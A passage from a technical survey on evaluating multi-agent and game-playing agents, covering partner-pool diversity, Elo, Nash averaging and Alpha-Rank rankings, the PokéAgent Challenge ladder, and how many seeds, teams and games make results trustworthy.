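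The easiest unfamiliar teammates to obtain are agents from other runs of the same method. If an agent fails with them, that is strong evidence that it has learned a private convention, but success shows little more than that the method is consistent, as the second row of the Hanabi table illustrates. Partners from other methods are a tougher test. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), most methods for the original Overcooked kitchens performed much worse when their partners came from another method.

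Benchmark designers widen the pool by varying the partners' algorithms, rewards and skill, and some then measure its variety. Zhang, Liang and colleagues did this for the training partners in their Overcooked study. For each state $s$, they compared how unpredictable the pool is as a whole with how unpredictable its members are individually:

$$\text{diversity}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[H\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}H\big(\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

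Here $\pi_j$ is the policy of partner $j$, $\bar\pi$ is the average of all $N$ policies, and $H$ is entropy, which is 0 when a policy always chooses the same action. If all the partners act alike, the diversity is 0. If half of them always go left and the other half always go right, the average policy chooses each direction half the time and the diversity is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The table gives the diversity for pools of eight partners, along with the difference between the two most similar partners in any kitchen.

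| Partner pool | Diversity | Most similar pair |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| CECP | 0.299 | 0.089 |

The first two methods are designed to make partners differ, but in one kitchen the second produced two practically identical partners. CECP had the least diverse pool overall and the best results with people. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pool, because CECP also trained in many kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next. The diversity measure also counts every difference in behaviour equally, so two cooks who walk to the same pot by different routes count as diverse, even if a partner could treat them alike.

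Chirra and colleagues object to artificial pools altogether, because partners can be varied and held out without resembling those an agent will meet in practice. They tested only with bots based on human play. This is the better choice if the agent will work with people, but a pool of average human-like partners could still miss the rare partner who causes a disaster. Melting Pot's scripted bots are useful for finding such cases, because a designer can make them stubborn or selfish.

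A single average over the pool hides these differences. A table with one row per partner is more informative, especially if it also gives each partner's score when it plays with agents of its own type, as Chirra and colleagues do for the Hanabi bots. That score shows roughly what was achievable with that partner, as a specialist's win rate does in a competitive matchup.

Most of these tests change the partners but keep each side's characters fixed. A player who joins strangers in a real team game often faces an unfamiliar line-up as well as unfamiliar teammates. Researchers could test both together by putting PACT's groups of strangers into SMACv2, where the armies change from battle to battle.

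## How should match results be turned into a ranking?

A cross-play table for eleven agents holds 55 results, one for each pair. A ranking reduces them to a single order, which loses some of the information. Researchers still need rankings, partly to decide which agents to study further. Angliss and colleagues used theirs to choose agents for their other tests, and their choice for the matches against people changed between versions of their paper. In the 2025 version, they chose the agent trained by fictitious play from the clone of human play. In the 2026 version, which had new training runs and a different ranking method, they chose the one trained by ordinary self-play from the clone.

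### Elo ratings

Elo, the rating system best known from chess, gives each player one number, $R$. The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two ratings:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

Under the Elo rating system, an agent rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to win 64% of games, and one rated 400 points above is expected to win 91%. On a live ladder, the winner of each game takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. If at most 32 points can change hands, beating an equally rated opponent earns 16 points and beating one rated 400 points higher earns 29.

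The formula also works backwards. If $i$ wins a fraction $p$ of its games against $j$, the implied rating gap is

$$D_{ij}=400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the 2025 version of their paper, Angliss and colleagues computed the implied gap for every pair of agents and chose the ratings that best matched all the gaps at once. These ratings let researchers compare agents that have never played each other, since A's results against B and B's results against C predict how A will do against C. That prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that one number can describe each agent's strength.

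### Three agents in a loop

The 2025 results for agents trained on a single team break that assumption. Fictitious play from scratch (FP) beat fictitious play from the clone (BCFP) 83–17. BCFP beat double oracle from scratch (DO) 83–17, and DO beat FP 62–38. Whatever ratings the three agents have, the gaps around this loop must add up to zero:

$$(R_{FP}-R_{BCFP})+(R_{BCFP}-R_{DO})+(R_{DO}-R_{FP})=0.$$

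The gaps that the results imply add up to

$$275.5+275.5+85.0=636.$$

The best compromise for these three agents alone spreads the error evenly, taking 212 points off each gap. It puts FP 63 points above BCFP and BCFP 63 points above DO, and this is what it predicts:

| Match | Actual win rate | Predicted by the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| FP against BCFP | 83% | 59.0% |
| BCFP against DO | 83% | 59.0% |
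| DO against FP | 62% | 32.5% |

The ratings understate two lopsided results and predict the wrong winner for the third match. No other set of three ratings could predict all three winners correctly, so the problem is the format.

Only DO's 62–38 win over FP could plausibly be luck. Two equal agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. The result has a large influence on the table. If we count only who won each pairing, 7 of the 165 possible groups of three agents form a loop, and 5 of those 7 include this win.

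In the full table, Elo put BCFP first with 1768 points and FP third with 1717, although FP won 83 of the 100 games between them. BCFP ranked higher because it beat weaker opponents more often than FP did. The published ratings have a standard deviation of almost exactly 200 points at every number of teams, evidently because Angliss and colleagues used an optional rescaling step in their method. Rating gaps in their table therefore don't convert directly into win rates, and the ratings can't show whether the agents grew closer in strength as the number of teams increased.

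### Nash averaging and Alpha-Rank

Two other methods handle loops without assuming that strength is a single number.

Nash averaging treats the table as a game in which two players each secretly pick an agent to play for them. It then finds the equilibrium, a mixture of agents that no single agent beats on average, and scores each agent by its average result against that mixture. For the three agents in the loop, the equilibrium is 42% FP, 15% BCFP and 42% DO. Each of them wins half its games against this mixture, so they tie. Unlike average win rates, these scores don't change if someone enters a second copy of an agent, because the two copies share the original's part of the mixture.

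Alpha-Rank models a population in which everyone uses the same agent. Occasionally, one member switches to another agent at random. If the new agent does well against the current one, it tends to take over the population. An agent's score is the long-run share of time the population spends using it. *α-Rank* (2019) reports that all three options in rock-paper-scissors tie for first with a score of 0.33. A parameter called α sets how strongly results affect takeovers. In the limit of infinite α, a new agent always takes over if it wins more than half its games and never does if it wins less than half.

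The next table shows both methods applied to the eight strongest agents' results in the 2025 single-team experiment. The Elo ratings are as published, and the other columns are calculated from the published win counts for all eleven agents. The Nash column gives the win rate against the equilibrium mixture, and the Alpha-Rank column uses infinite α.

| Agent | Average win rate | Elo | Nash averaging | Alpha-Rank |
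|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, then fictitious play (BCFP) | 75.7% | 1768 | 36.3% | 15.3% |
| Fictitious play from scratch (FP) | 72.8% | 1717 | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| Clone, then self-play | 70.9% | 1721 | 46.5% | 13.1% |
| Self-play from scratch | 65.4% | 1681 | 42.0% | 8.7% |
| Rule-based player | 61.6% | 1621 | 50.0% | 6.5% |
| Clone, then double oracle | 59.2% | 1627 | 34.4% | 1.8% |
| Double oracle from scratch (DO) | 47.6% | 1573 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
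| Always the highest-power move | 44.0% | 1520 | 44.6% | 0% |

BCFP comes first by average win rate and by Elo, second by Alpha-Rank, and seventh by Nash averaging. The Nash equilibrium is 69% FP, 17% the rule-based player and 14% DO, so an agent's Nash score depends mostly on how it does against FP, the opponent BCFP does worst against. Oddly, a player that always picks the highest-power move scores above BCFP under Nash averaging, even though BCFP beat it 94–6, and the rule-based player ties for first, mainly because it beat DO 100–0.

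Both methods are sensitive to a single result here. If DO had won 49 games against FP instead of 62, FP would have beaten every other agent. The Nash mixture would then have been FP alone, and FP's Alpha-Rank score would have been 100%. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out that researchers rarely know the true table and have to estimate it from a sample of games. With infinite α, Alpha-Rank also treats a 51–49 win like a 100–0 win. A smaller α takes the margins into account, but researchers have to choose its value.

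Nash averaging suits two-player games with opposing interests, such as Pokémon. In other games, the equilibrium it relies on can be too hard to compute, and there may be several. Alpha-Rank works for any number of players, even when their interests partly agree. Neither method predicts how often one agent will beat another, which Elo is designed to do.

Angliss and colleagues replaced Elo with Alpha-Rank in the 2026 version. This was reasonable for picking the best agent from a pool with loops, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but readers who want to know how the agents compare still need the table of win rates.

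### Fewer loops with more teams

According to the 2025 version of the paper, the tables became "more transitive" as the number of training teams grew, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A is more likely to beat C. The win counts support this, with seven loops for one training team, none for three teams, and three for ten teams. Each of the loops with ten teams includes a result of 52–48 or closer, which could easily be chance.

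The 2026 version says only that the tables became less noisy, which is a slightly different claim, and offers two explanations. The first is that all the learning methods play worse with more teams. The 2025 win rates against fixed opponents give this little support, since they showed no clear decline. The second is that averaging over more matchups cancels out the quirks of individual ones. The results of the rule-based player against double oracle from scratch fit this well. The rule-based player won 100 of 100 games with one team, 53 with three and 48 with ten.

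If the second explanation is right, the loops may still exist within particular matchups. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with one team, and all three results are reversed with another. Averaged over both teams, the three agents would look equal.

### Different opponents, different teams, different order

In the single-team table, BCFP's average win rate is 75.7% and FP's is 72.8%. Excluding one weak, hand-written opponent that always picks the highest-power move lowers BCFP's average to 73.7% and raises FP's to 75.1%, so the top two swap places.

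The mix of entrants doesn't always affect the ranking this much. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a competition in which coding agents set tasks for one another, the organisers added an eleventh agent after the first ten had all played each other, and the order of the original ten didn't change. But this was a mild test, because the newcomer played only 5 of the 50 matches and nothing suggests that its style was especially difficult for some of the others.

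The choice of teams can change a ranking just as much. Yu rated 648 Pokémon teams from 18,000 games in which the same agent played both sides, so the ratings describe how strong each team is when that agent plays it. These ratings agreed only weakly with a separate set based on games among 16 of the teams (a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order). When Yu had the 32 highest-rated teams play one another, the two with the highest ratings won only 45% and 43% of their games, and a team that had recently won a major human tournament finished last.

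Yu then took the best teams from that contest to the public ladder, where they did no better than the mid-ranking teams Yu had used before, winning 56% of 142 sets compared with 59% and 60% in the two earlier runs. A rating earned against one pool of teams is therefore a poor guide to results against another. This is probably true of agents too, since VGC-Bench's specialists and generalists swapped places in the ranking when the teams changed.

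A ranking based on ordinary matches can miss a weakness, even when the opponent pool is well chosen. Yu replaced the equilibrium calculation in the agent's search with a simpler method. The two versions performed about equally, with the simpler one winning 51.7% of 2,048 games. But an opponent that knew the agent's strategy and its own hidden information beat the simpler version 83.6% of the time and the original only 49.6%.

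### Average team or worst team?

Suppose agent A wins 60% of its games with each of ten teams, while agent B wins 70% with nine of them and 10% with the tenth. B has the higher average win rate, 64%, but A has the higher minimum.

Whether A or B should rank higher depends on who chooses the teams. If the agents choose their own, B can avoid its bad team, so its 10% result doesn't matter. If the ten teams belong to the opponents, anyone who has studied B will use the tenth, so A is the safer agent. If a researcher assigns teams at random to find out how broadly an agent can play, the average is a fair summary, but it should be reported with the worst results because it hides them.

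A low win rate with one team can reflect a weak team rather than a weak agent, as with the unfair matchups in Honor of Kings. In Yu's contest among 32 teams, the best team won 76% of its games and the worst won 25%, although the same agent played both sides. An agent's worst result should therefore also be compared with a reference agent's result with the same team.

### An open ladder: the PokéAgent Challenge

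A benchmark such as VGC-Bench fixes the pool of agents in advance, whereas the pool on an open ladder keeps changing because anyone can join. The PokéAgent Challenge, described by Karten and colleagues, began as a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and is now a permanent leaderboard. Its battling track uses singles formats, mainly one from the first generation of Pokémon games and one from the ninth. Agents play on a separate Showdown server, where the organisers also run their own agents so that newcomers always have opponents of known strength. During the competition, the organisers kept some of these agents private, so entrants could face them only on the ladder.

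An agent's raw win rate on a ladder is a poor measure of its skill, because the server pairs players with similar ratings, which pushes everyone's win rate towards 50%. Showdown therefore reports GXE, an estimate of how often a player would beat a random opponent from the ladder. Yu's agent won 53% and 56% of its individual games in its first two runs, but its GXE was 72–74%.

GXE still depends on who else is on the ladder. PA-Agent, which won the first-generation tournament, had a GXE of about 80% in the qualifying round, and the Metamon project's strongest agent had 82% in the same format on the public ladder. PA-Agent was playing other AI agents and the Metamon agent was playing people, so the similar scores don't show that the two are about equally good.

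The main rating on the leaderboard is a Bradley–Terry rating fitted to an agent's full match history. Each agent has a strength $s$, and the model predicts

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}.$$

With $s=10^{R/400}$, this is exactly Elo's formula, so the model can't represent loops either. Only the fitting differs. Ladder Elo updates after every game and gives recent results more weight, while the Bradley–Terry fit finds the strengths that make the whole set of results most likely, regardless of order. Ignoring order makes sense for agents that don't change during the evaluation, but Elo suits people better because they improve.

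A live rating can fluctuate a lot. In Yu's first ladder run, the agent peaked at 1492, inside the format's top 500, but fell out of the top 500 within ten sets. Yu reports the agent's strength as 1350–1400, the range its rating kept returning to, rather than its peak.

Karten and colleagues compared rating methods on more than 1.6 million matches. The methods gave the same top three agents but different orders below them, and Elo's ranking differed from Bradley–Terry's even where the error bars did not overlap. Glicko-1, a version of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, came close to the Bradley–Terry order while still updating after every game.

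The qualifying rules were a compromise between these methods. The PokéAgent Challenge website had announced that the top eight by Elo would qualify, provided their ratings were certain enough. Instead, the top two by Elo qualified, along with the next six by Bradley–Terry. The Bradley–Terry places required at least 250 battles, which some entrants might not have been able to complete. The Elo places also gave teams a chance to recover from a bad start.

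The finals were knock-out matches of up to 99 battles, won by the first agent to win 50 battles. Long matches reduce the role of luck. An agent with a 55% chance in each battle wins a best-of-three match 57% of the time and a best-of-99 match 84% of the time. PA-Agent won its final 50–28. FoulPlay, a program that searches ahead using a hand-written evaluation of positions, won the ninth-generation final 50–14. Both had also come first in qualifying.

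Long matches don't solve the problem of loops, though. Suppose FP usually beats BCFP, BCFP usually beats DO, and DO usually beats FP, and the three enter a knock-out like this one, with one of them skipping the first round. If FP and BCFP play first, for example, FP wins and then loses to DO. With best-of-99 matches, the agent that skips the first round becomes champion about 99% of the time, whichever agent it is.

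### Specialists and language models in 2025

All the leading battling entries in 2025 used reinforcement learning or search, and none relied on a language model to choose its moves. Of the 16 qualifying places, 13 went to teams that had built on the organisers' reinforcement learning agents. Karten and colleagues observed that weaker language models often followed a small mistake with several worse ones. But the ladder understated language models' ability, because slow ones switched to simpler fallback methods or lost on time. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with almost unlimited thinking time.

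The results showing this gap date from 2025 and early 2026. The language models that Karten and colleagues tested in March 2026 included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have released much stronger ones since. A Pokémon entrant could also have a language model write a program to play the game rather than choose every move itself, an approach that worked well for newer models in the Hanabi and Overcooked experiments.

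### Who picks the teams?

The competition's rules let agents "pick their own Pokémon teams and change teams between battles", so an entrant meets many opposing teams but needs to play only a few well. PA-Agent's developers tested candidate teams against more than 50 line-ups and kept those that won over 60% of their games. Choosing teams this way is a legitimate skill, and human players do the same before a tournament. But a high ladder rating may partly reflect a good choice of team, and it doesn't show that the agent can play well with many different teams.

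The organisers could test the missing half without building much new. The server could assign each side a random team from a held-out part of the organisers' released collection, and each pair of agents could play every matchup from both sides. Comparing the resulting ranking with the existing one would show which agents depend on their usual teams.

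## How many teams, games and training runs make a result trustworthy?

Rankings are based on win rates, and luck affects each win rate in three ways. Attacks miss and players guess wrong, so the better agent loses some games. The test teams are a sample, and a different sample might suit the agent better. Training is partly random, so repeating it with a new random seed can produce a stronger or weaker agent. Playing more games reduces only the first kind of luck.

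### Where the ±0.03 comes from

If an agent truly wins a fraction $p$ of its games, its measured win rate over $n$ independent games has a standard error (its typical distance from $p$) of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. An interval that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured value contains the true one about 95% of the time. The margin is widest when the agents are equal, and for 1,000 games it is then

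$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1000}}\approx0.031 .$$

This is the ±0.03 that Angliss and colleagues report. For 100 games the formula gives 0.098, which matches the ±0.10 they report for their language-model player.

The formula treats the 1,000 games as independent, but they come in five blocks of 200, one per training seed. All the games in a block use the same trained networks, so an unlucky training run affects all 200. The ±0.03 therefore describes how much the result would change if the same agents played another 1,000 games, but not how much it would change with newly trained agents.

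### Five training runs

Suppose the specialist's win rates against the 64-team agent in the five seeds were 57%, 63%, 70%, 76% and 83%. These numbers are invented, but they average 69.8%, the published figure for the shared team. Their standard deviation, or spread, is about 0.10, which gives a margin of

$$1.96\times\frac{0.10}{\sqrt5}\approx0.088,$$

nearly three times the reported one. Even this is too narrow. The factor 1.96 is right when the spread is known, and five runs give only a rough idea of it. Student's t-distribution corrects for this with a larger factor, which is 2.78 for five runs.

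| Training runs | Factor | 95% margin if the spread is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ±0.90 |
| 3 | 4.30 | ±0.25 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±0.12 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±0.07 |
| 20 | 2.09 | ±0.05 |

VGC-Bench's main finding would hold even with a margin of error of 12 points, since the specialist wins 69.8% with the shared team and 33.1% with unseen ones. The smaller differences between agents trained on different numbers of teams might not. With unseen teams, the 64-team agent won 56.4% of its games against the 16-team agent, and a spread of just over 0.05 between seeds would bring 50% inside the interval. Chance alone produces a spread of 0.035 between blocks of 200 games. All six comparisons in that test favour the agent with more training teams, which is some reassurance, though they all involve the same few agents.

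A researcher needs roughly $7.85\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs to have about an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of $\delta$ over 50%, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. A lead of 6 percentage points takes about 22 runs if the standard deviation is 0.10 and about 6 if it is 0.05.

Results from three training runs, the number used for the SMACv2 baselines, can look more precise than they are. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, includes 20 runs of every baseline on eight tasks. The 95% margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to have similar scores.

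Error bars can also mislead. Wei and colleagues draw theirs as one standard deviation over five seeds, but a 95% margin for the mean would be 1.24 times as long, or 2.5 times as long with three seeds. With 98 rounds per task, chance in the games alone also leaves a margin of about 10 percentage points on the win rate in an even matchup.

A single training run is sometimes enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, defends using one for measurements whose variation can be bounded with data from that run, but not for comparing training methods.

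### What the two versions of VGC-Bench can resolve

The generalisation test changed greatly between the two versions of the benchmark. The table counts team A against team B and team B against team A as two matchups. The margins of error account only for chance in the games.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen teams | 4 | 72 |
| Ordered matchups | 16 | 5,184 |
| Games per pair of agents | 100 | 1,000 |
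| Games per matchup, on average | 6.25 | 0.19 |
| Margin for the overall win rate | ±10 points | ±3 points |
| Margin for one of an agent's teams | ±20 points | ±26 points |
| Margin for one matchup | ±39 points | Most matchups never played |

The 2025 design could detect a gap of 67–33 but not one of 55–45, and it provided little evidence about teams other than those four. The 2026 design is much better for estimating an agent's average performance over tournament teams, but worse for finding out which teams it plays badly.

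Measuring one matchup to within 10 points takes about 96 games, so covering all 5,184 would take about half a million games for each pair of agents. Sorting the teams into, say, six styles would require far fewer games. That gives 36 kinds of matchup with about 28 games each and a margin of 19 points, which would reveal a severe weakness against one style but not a mild one.

### More teams or more games per team?

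Suppose a tester draws $T$ teams for an agent and plays $g$ games with each, against a fresh opposing team every time. Let $\sigma_T$ be the spread of the agent's true win rate from team to team. The variance of the measured average, which is the square of its standard error, is

$$\text{variance}=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}+\frac{p(1-p)-\sigma_T^2}{T\,g}.$$

The first term comes from which teams the tester drew, and the second from chance in the games. With a fixed budget of $T\times g$ games, the second term stays the same however the tester divides them, while the first shrinks as teams are added. So it is always better to add teams. For 1,000 games, an average win rate of 50% and a team-to-team spread of 0.15:

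| Teams | Games per team | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | ±15.0 points |
| 20 | 50 | ±7.2 points |
| 72 | about 14 | ±4.6 points |
| 200 | 5 | ±3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | ±3.1 points |

Good teams are not free, though. If finding and checking a new team costs as much as $k$ games, the best number of games per team is

$$g^*=\sqrt{k\;\frac{p(1-p)-\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2}} .$$

With $k=20$ and the same spread, that is about 14 games per team, close to what 1,000 games over 72 teams provides. If many of the 72 teams are near-duplicates, they provide only as much information as a smaller number of distinct teams.

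Testing with more teams or games doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.10, then with five runs, training contributes $0.10^2/5=0.002$ to the variance, while the 72 teams and 1,000 games together contribute 0.00054. Under these assumptions, an extra training run improves VGC-Bench's precision far more than extra games do, although it takes much more computing time.

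### Playing both sides of a matchup

A tester can also remove some luck by design. Suppose team A beats team B 80% of the time when equally good agents play. If the tester assigns sides at random, an agent that happens to get team A in both of two games looks strong. If the agents swap teams after the first game, each has the good team once. The variance of an agent's average over two games falls from 0.125 to

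$$\frac{0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8}{4}=0.08,$$

the same precision as 56% more games with random sides. Swapping gains nothing in an even matchup.

The same idea helps when two agents face a common opponent instead of each other. If both play the same list of matchups, a hard matchup lowers both scores, and most of its effect cancels in the difference. Sharma (2025) derives the general gain from pairing in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* If two systems' paired results have correlation $\rho$ and similar spreads, then $r$ paired runs estimate the difference as precisely as $r/(1-\rho)$ independent runs. With a correlation of 0.8, that is five times as many runs.

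Sharma tested pairing on a simulated economy, comparing a government that could pay a universal basic income with one that could not. With 44 runs in total, the paired analysis put the effect on wealth inequality between −0.052 and −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave a range of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. However, Sharma paired runs by random seed, and two agents trained by self-play may have little in common even if they start from the same seed. Shared matchups are a safer basis for pairing in games. If the paired results were negatively correlated, pairing would give a less precise estimate than independent runs.

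VGC-Bench already has part of this design, because the four agents in each seed trained on nested sets of teams. The next step is to report each seed's result separately, so that readers can see whether the generalist beat the specialist in every one. Five seeds are still few, because if two methods were equally good, one or the other would win in every seed 6.25% of the time.

### What papers report

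*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative agents published between 2016 and 2022. A third gave no measure of uncertainty. Papers also reported very different win rates for the same algorithm, QMIX, on the same SMAC map, and differences in game version and training time explained only some of the variation.

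Gorsane and colleagues also used the original SMAC data to show that the choice of maps can change which algorithm looks better. Across all 14 maps, QMIX beat VDN. On a subset of six, two from each level of difficulty, the two did not differ in final performance and VDN learned faster. An author who picks maps after seeing the results could therefore choose which algorithm wins, so Gorsane and colleagues want each benchmark's designers to fix a compulsory set of maps. Their protocol asks for 10 training runs, with 32 test games at each check during training and 320 games for the best policy found.

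Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how unreliable small samples are. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small groups of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Differences between algorithms often depended on which runs they drew, and the published figures would have ranked at least one pair the wrong way round. They recommend reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and calculating them with a stratified bootstrap:

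1. For each task, draw as many runs as there were originally, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Compute the average score over all the tasks.
3. Repeat many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

These bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs but worked well with ten. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but notes that it generally needs more data than Student's t to give tight intervals.

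The recipe needs to change for team generalisation. The Atari experiments trained a separate network for each game, so resampling each game separately made sense. A generalist uses one network for every team, so a bad training run lowers its scores with all of them. A tester should therefore resample whole training runs and then teams, or the interval will be too narrow for the same reason the ±0.03 was.

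Agarwal and colleagues also prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of scores before averaging. This summary is stable but would discard the teams that an agent plays worst. They suggest performance profiles too, which suit this problem better. A profile shows what share of the scores exceeds each level, so a reader can see whether an agent wins at least 40% of its games with nearly every team or with only half of them. Agarwal and colleagues advise against simple significance tests, partly because people misread non-significant results such as LeRoy and Kolb's.

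There is little sign that practice improved quickly. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022 to the survey and found that most of the problems remained, including missing measures of uncertainty. A later meta-analysis, *Quantifying Statistical Heterogeneity and Reproducibility in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), pooled 22 studies of five standard algorithms on five SMAC maps. In 17 of the 25 algorithm-map combinations, at least 80% of the variation came from differences between studies rather than chance within them. QMIX averaged 88% on the easy map 1c3s5z, but the range expected for a new study extended below 50%.

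The meta-analysis included only papers that reported the spread of their results, so it can't show whether reporting has improved. It does point to another source of uncertainty, because running five seeds in one laboratory doesn't show what another laboratory would get. Other researchers can test the same networks when the models are public, as VGC-Bench's are, but they would have to train new networks to test the method.

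### Choosing the winner on the test teams

The top score on a leaderboard is usually too high, for the same reason as the best result among an exploiter's saved versions. Suppose 100 people submit equally good agents to a leaderboard with 72 held-out teams, and each agent plays 1,000 games against a reference opponent. Each agent's true win rate averages 50% across teams, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and each has its own strong and weak teams. The standard error is then 2.3 points, as in the table above. The highest of the 100 scores will typically be 2.5 standard errors too high, or about 56%.

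If the winner plays 1,000 new games with the same 72 teams, its score will fall to about 53%, because some of its lead came from lucky games. The remaining 3 points above 50% come from how well this agent happens to suit these teams, and only testing with new teams will remove them. If entrants adjust their agents after each score, they can increase this advantage without making the agents better with other teams.

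Reporting the best score instead of the final one can change conclusions. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published results for CURL, an Atari method, were maximum scores, whereas those for other methods were scores at the end of training. When they scored a rival method, DER, the same way as CURL, its results were far better than CURL's published ones.

VGC-Bench mostly avoids this problem in its generalisation test, because Angliss and colleagues picked their agents by cross-play among agents trained on the same number of teams, not by results on the 72 unseen teams. The performance test avoids it less well. They chose the specialist's training method partly by its results with the team used in the test, but chose the 64-team agent's method by its results with all 64 teams. This probably favours the specialist a little, but the effect should be much smaller than its 20-point lead.

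A public leaderboard would need two sets of held-out teams. Entrants could see their scores on the first set as often as the organisers allowed, but the second would be used only once, for the final ranking. The Melting Pot contest came close to this with its practice scenarios. In Pokémon, the teams are easy to replace afterwards because each rule change brings new tournament teams that no earlier entrant could have tuned an agent to.
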